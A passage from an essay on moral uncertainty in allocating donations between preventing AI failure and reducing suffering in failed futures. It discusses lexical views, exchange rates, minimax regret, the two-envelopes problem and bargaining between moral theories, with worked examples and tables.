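Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff would do little to change how a lexical view divides the AI budget anyway. If the chance of severe suffering is about one in 1,000 under every plan, it is far above any plausible cutoff and can't be ignored. A difference of one in a trillion between two plans would then still decide between them. Avoiding this would require a rule for ignoring small differences, but enough small differences can add up to a large one.

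In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses this accumulation to argue against lexical views. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems better than taking an absurdly small chance of preventing one torture. If the same choice arises in enough distant galaxies, and what happens in one has no bearing on the others, sparing the toes should be better in all of them together. Across all the galaxies, the alternative would prevent about one torture on average. So preventing enough stubbed toes is better than preventing a torture.

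Bergman would reject the first step, since on his view even such a tiny chance takes priority. He admits that this makes him somewhat uncomfortable and that he is inclined to round astronomically small probabilities down to zero. But he argues that they are not zero, and that on some theories of physics they correspond to suffering that really happens somewhere. His position avoids the problems with cutoffs, but it makes the whole decision depend on the smallest and least reliable parts of a forecast.

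### Lexical priority in practice

Vinding replies to a related objection, that someone with a lexical view would have to spend everything on a few projects aimed directly at extreme suffering. Such a person might, for example, give equal priority to preventing premature deaths, which would be a further reason to prevent AI failure.

Even for a donor who cares only about extreme suffering, the best use of money changes as projects receive funding, as in the example with diminishing returns. Vinding adds that humanity would need many kinds of knowledge and cooperation to reduce such suffering. An individual donor may still have good reason to concentrate her money on one cause, but she must first find out which is best, and that may require exploring several.

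Vinding also denies that a lexical view means ignoring suffering that looks mild. Nobody can be sure from the outside how intense it is. Suppose we can help either a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer severely, or a million larger beings, each with a 51% chance. The small beings probably cannot suffer severely, but the expected number who can is 100 million, compared with 510,000 of the larger ones. If both groups reach their worst states equally often, helping the small beings should prevent a much larger amount of severe suffering.

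The same reasoning applies to softening. Someone with a high threshold might still want to reduce worker programs' distress even if it seems moderate, because some of it could be agony. In the earlier example, the project that improved the worker programs' lives achieved nothing if only agony counted. If each unit of their distress had a 10% chance of being agony, the project would avert 4.5 units of expected severe suffering, nearly as much as the 5 units averted by halving the number of sign flips.

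This kind of uncertainty makes priorities less abrupt, because a project's value rises gradually with its chance of averting severe suffering. But the problem of tiny probabilities remains, because two plans will almost never have exactly the same expected severe suffering, so happiness will almost never decide between them.

Vinding, however, warns against relying only on expected values when the probabilities may be badly wrong. A commenter on Bergman's essay suggested that happiness would matter more often if people used imprecise probabilities. Suppose a donor can say only that β, softening's productivity in the example, is between 2 and 6. The lexical split then gives softening between 75% and 92% of the budget, and she cannot tell from her evidence which split in that range would minimize severe suffering. If she treats these splits as tied and breaks the tie by minimizing lost happiness,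 she should give softening 75%, because that split makes failure least likely.

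## How sensitive is the best split to the exchange rate chosen?

A donor may be even less sure of her exchange rate than of softening's productivity, and how much this matters depends on where her rate lies. In the example with constant proportional returns, where α = 0.5, β = 2 and s₀/H = 0.001, the best split gives softening nothing at rates up to 333 and the whole budget at rates above about 2,460. The whole shift occurs as the exchange rate, w, rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

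People defend rates from 1 to hundreds of millions or infinity, but the best split changes only within a range of less than one order of magnitude. Two people with rates of 5 and 200 should split their money the same way, as should two people with rates of 5,000 and 5 million. However, rates of 300 and 3,000, which few people could tell apart by introspection, lead to opposite plans.

### Errors in the other inputs

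The best split depends only on the product of the exchange rate w and the forecast s₀/H, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. At a rate of 333 and a forecast of 0.001, softening gets nothing, but raising either number tenfold gives it the whole budget.

The forecast is uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. Suppose a donor thinks that w lies between 100 and 10,000, and s₀/H between a millionth and 1. Even if she knew that w was exactly 1,000, the product would still lie between 0.001 and 1,000. Softening should get nothing when the product is below about 0.33 and everything when it is above about 2.5, so settling the moral question would still leave every split possible.

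The returns α and β decide whether w matters at all. The table keeps s₀/H at 0.001.

| Prevention's return α | Softening's return β | Rate at which softening first gets money | Rate at which softening gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 333 | 2,460 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 143 | 7,800 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 26 | 190 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 9,000 | 66,500 |

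A change in α moves both rates by the same factor, while a larger β also widens the gap between them. A donor with a rate of 1,000 should give everything to softening if α is 0.05, 55% if it is 0.5, and nothing if it is 1.8. Nobody has measured α, so she could be certain of her values and still not know how to split her donation.

The width of the gap also depends on the assumption of constant proportional returns. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, softening's share of the budget was 29% at an exchange rate of 1,000 and 70% at 10,000, so an error in w shifts only part of the budget.

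### The cost of choosing the wrong rate

A large change in the split may not increase the expected loss much. The next table again uses α = 0.5 and β = 2, and shows the expected loss of four plans at two possible true exchange rates. The percentages show how far each loss exceeds the lowest loss possible with the same budget at that rate.

| Split | Expected loss if w = 100 | Expected loss if w = 10,000 |
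|---|---|---|
| All prevention | 67 (the best) | 667 (184% above the best) |
| Half to each | 81 (21% above) | 364 (55% above) |
| 67% to softening | 87 (30% above) | 307 (30% above) |
| All softening | 101 (52% above) | 235 (the best) |

An even split avoids the worst mistake because spending on each side has diminishing returns. Half the budget achieves 56% of the cut in probability that the whole budget could achieve, and the other half achieves 73% of the possible cut in suffering. The even split would be optimal at a rate of about 900, but it is not optimal at either rate. Its worst case is also worse than that of spending everything on softening, which is never more than 52% above the best. Giving softening 67% of the budget has a better worst case than both, at 30% above the best for either rate.

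Economists call the gap between a plan's result and the best possible result "regret". Under the minimax-regret rule, a planner chooses the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. Manski uses this rule to argue that a planner who does not know which policy is best should often diversify. He also discusses the subject in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2025).

The rule can cover every exchange rate at once. In this example, giving softening 75% of the budget keeps the loss within about 45% of the lowest possible loss at any exchange rate. At extremely high rates, the loss could be 112% above the lowest possible if the budget is split evenly, and 348% above it if the whole budget goes to prevention.

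These limits depend on the shape of the returns. With the linear returns used earlier, an even split would be 28% above the best at an exchange rate of 100 and 87% above it at 10,000. With the diminishing returns, the figures are 25% and 3%.

A different argument for equal shares comes from finance. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal. If all the options are highly and similarly uncertain, dividing money equally comes close to maximising the lowest expected value the investor might face. Prevention and softening probably don't meet this condition, because softening ideas are much less developed. The result also depends on how one lists the options, since doing nothing would get a third of the money if it counted as a third equally uncertain option.

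The recommended percentages also depend on the unit in which the donor measures regret. The minimax-regret rule gives softening 85% of the budget if she uses units of happiness, but 14% if she uses units of suffering. One unit of suffering equals 100 units of happiness at the lower exchange rate and 10,000 at the higher one, so switching from happiness to suffering shrinks regret at the higher rate 100 times more than at the lower rate. The same problem arises if she averages the exchange rates.

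### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a donor thinks rates of 1 and 1,000,000 are equally likely. Her average rate depends on which unit she holds fixed, as in the earlier case of a woman torn between rates of 1 and 11. It is about 500,000 if she fixes the value of happiness and about 2 if she fixes the badness of suffering. In the running example, she would spend the whole budget on softening if she used the first average and on prevention if she used the second.

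She could get any rate between 1 and 1,000,000 by choosing other scales. The geometric mean, 1,000, is the same in both units, but that does not make it correct. Both the geometric mean and the average in units of happiness become infinite if she gives any credence to a lexical view. But the average in units of suffering is only about 1.1 if she gives 10% credence to a lexical view and 90% to equal weights.

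This is a form of the two-envelopes problem. In the original puzzle, one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. A person holding one envelope reasons that the other is equally likely to contain half or double her amount, so switching seems to gain 25% on average. But she could reason the same way after switching, so the argument must contain a mistake.

Brian Tomasik describes the moral version in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. He credits Carl Shulman with suggesting the comparison in 2013. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian scores Jim's happiness at 10 and his suffering at −1. A weak negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one, so could score them at 10 and −100, or at 0.1 and −1.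 If the two theories are equally likely, Jim's life has an average value of −40.5 when the negative utilitarian uses 10 and −100, and about +4 when they use 0.1 and −1.

Both scorings describe the same negative utilitarian, because multiplying all of a theory's values by a positive number leaves its recommendations unchanged. The multiplication does affect the theory's influence when theories are averaged. Tomasik concludes that there is no uniquely correct way to put two moral theories on one scale.

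Uncertainty about facts does not raise this problem if the donor's values stay the same. If she thinks s₀/H is equally likely to be 0.000001 or 0.01, and H is the same in both cases, she can average the two values to get about 0.005, which gives a critical rate of 67. To average values of w in the same way, she must first choose a scale.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano cited posts by Tomasik and Shulman when he rejected the suggestion that s-risks might be a million times worse than extinction risks. He argued for dividing the expected badness of an s-risk by the expected badness of extinction. This differs from averaging the ratio between them, so a 50% chance that the ratio is two million does not make s-risks a million times worse in expectation.

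Shulman's post appears to be *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which is about the resources needed to create happiness and suffering, not how to average values. It is relevant to another part of Christiano's reply, where he guessed there was more than a 25% chance that good things could be created as efficiently as bad ones.

That guess can make an enormous difference. Suppose an s-risk would contain 1,000,000 units of badness, and extinction has a 25% chance of destroying 1,000,000 units of good and a 75% chance of destroying 1 unit. The ratio of the s-risk's badness to extinction's averages about 750,000, but the s-risk's expected badness is only about 4 times extinction's. The 25% chance of a very good future accounts for almost all of the expected loss from extinction but adds almost nothing to the average ratio.

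The objection succeeds here because every outcome is on one scale and only the facts are uncertain. If the donor is also unsure how to weigh suffering, the expected values depend on the scale. Christiano's argument therefore shows that one calculation is mistaken, but it doesn't establish the correct exchange rate. The person he was answering replied that he was less morally uncertain about human suffering than about the insects and quarks in Tomasik's post.

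### Choosing a common scale

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes keeping the value of human welfare fixed, since we know it from our own experience, and asking how far other beings, such as chickens, have anything similar. Most of the uncertainty then concerns facts about chickens' minds. This approach could help forecast s₀, which involves comparing a digital mind's suffering with a person's.

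It does not settle w, because people experience both happiness and suffering directly. The essay notes that the problem returns whenever there are several human reference points. If some unpleasant experience is equally likely to matter half or twice as much as some unmet preference, each appears 25% more important on average when the other is the unit of measurement. The essay suggests using each reference point separately and combining the results with a method that needs no common scale.

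*Intertheoretic value comparison* recommends comparing only theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison. For exchange rates, the comparison then depends on the reason for a high rate. If two views agree about the value of happiness and differ only over how much worse suffering is, it makes sense to keep the value of happiness fixed, and even odds on rates of 1 and 1,000,000 give a rate of about 500,000. If they agree about suffering but differ over whether creating happy people is valuable, it makes more sense to keep the value of suffering fixed, and the same odds give a rate of about 2. The recommendation doesn't settle which rate a donor should use if she can't say which disagreement she has in mind.

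Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, uses the donor's desires to set the scale. The donor should ask how strongly she would want each option if a given theory were true, and average those strengths. Suppose she would prefer all prevention to all softening by 10 points if the true rate were 1, but would prefer all softening by 30 points if it were 1,000,000. With even odds, she should prefer all softening by an average of 10 points. The stakes still matter, but a rate of 1,000,000 does not have to count for a million times as much as a rate of 1.

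The method's drawback is that it permits almost anything. Two donors with the same forecasts and credences could choose opposite plans because one would care less about suffering than the other would, even if she believed it mattered enormously. Makins accepts this because his theory concerns how people can best pursue their own aims, and he allows that those aims may still deserve moral criticism. Some philosophers also doubt that desires under different suppositions can be compared. Makins answers that people compare them all the time, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

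Another approach is the zero-one rule, which gives every theory the same range by scoring its best available option 1 and its worst 0. In the running example, with even odds on rates of 1 and 1,000,000, this would give softening about 46% of the budget. But adding an option can stretch one theory's range and change the result. Tomasik also points out that the rule favours views that are easy to satisfy. Someone torn between egoism and concern for all animals would probably have to act selfishly, because she can improve her own life by a much larger fraction of its range.

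Gustafsson objects more generally to methods that avoid comparing theories' values. He argues that these methods can recommend a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all plausible. His objection applies to variance normalization, among other methods, which gives theories equal spread instead of equal range.

Changing the credences instead of the scale has its own risks. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines methods that let the context of a decision change an agent's confidence in different moral theories, and proves that a class of these methods can fail to follow a unanimous verdict. Such a method might not choose prevention over softening even when every exchange rate under consideration favours prevention.

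### Dividing the budget between moral views

A donor can also avoid averaging by giving each view its own share of the money. Tomasik prefers this approach and imagines factions in his mind that bargain over resources. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a detailed version, in which each view controls a share of the budget equal to the donor's credence in it, and two views can trade if both would gain.

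If rates of 1 and 1,000,000 are equally likely and each is allotted half the budget, the half for the rate of 1 goes to prevention and the other half goes to softening. No trade would improve the split under both rates, because any change that is better under one is worse under the other. If the higher rate were only 500, the best split under that rate would put 20% of the whole budget into softening, so the rest of its half would go to prevention.

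Trade between views matters more when their spending would otherwise cancel out. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, one view favors funding fertility treatment and another favors funding contraception. Dividing the money equally would achieve nothing by either view's standards, so a trade would fund malaria nets, which are second best on both. Similarly, if a donor gave some credence to a view on which preventing AI failure was harmful, a trade between her views might fund work that reduces the suffering in successful futures.

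John Nash's bargaining rule needs no common unit, because multiplying all of one view's values by ten doesn't change the result. Enormous stakes also don't let a view with a tiny credence dominate the budget. In the AI case, a view with 1% credence determines how 1% of the money is spent, whether its exchange rate is ten thousand or a trillion. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this a strength, but someone who thinks higher stakes should always bring more influence will see it as a defect.

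The method works less well for choices that can't be split the way money can. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its credence. They apply it to a case where one theory, with 10% credence, requires killing a man to save two strangers, so the lottery gives a 10% chance of killing him. One of the three researchers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a version that picks the option most likely to win. With even odds, that version permits either option, so it doesn't help a donor choose.

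The result can also depend on which decisions the bargain covers, an issue Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. If a donor's views bargain over several budgets together, each view may give up influence over budgets that matter less to it in exchange for influence over those that matter more. Bargaining over each budget separately rules out that trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including whatever plans the person is capable of deciding on now, though they leave open exactly what that means.

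### Recommendations that hold at many exchange rates

Under the model's original assumptions, if softening's proportional return is no higher than prevention's, the best split gives prevention the whole budget at every finite exchange rate. Choosing a split in that case doesn't require a method for combining rates.

Very cheap safeguards can be worthwhile at every rate from 1 upwards. Suppose sanity checks would remove 90% of the suffering in a failure, and the rest of the budget goes to prevention. With α = 0.5 and s₀/H = 0.001, someone with a rate of 1 should pay for the checks if they cost less than about 0.18% of the budget, and someone with a rate of 100 should pay up to 17%. Everyone with a rate of at least 1 can therefore support checks that cost 0.1%, even if they disagree about larger softening projects.

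In its beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk makes the broader claim that moral uncertainty makes reducing s-risks an especially robust cause, because preventing intense suffering is the top priority on several plausible views and a high priority on many others. The formula only partly supports this. Softening does some good at every rate above zero, but that does not make it the best use of a large budget. At a rate of 1 in the running example, removing all the suffering from failures would do only as much good as cutting the probability of failure by 0.1%.

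A donor can also fund some of each kind of work and adjust the split as she learns, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. Early projects might show whether softening works well enough for the exchange rate to matter. Their results could improve her estimates of α and β, and perhaps of s₀, but would not determine what w should be.
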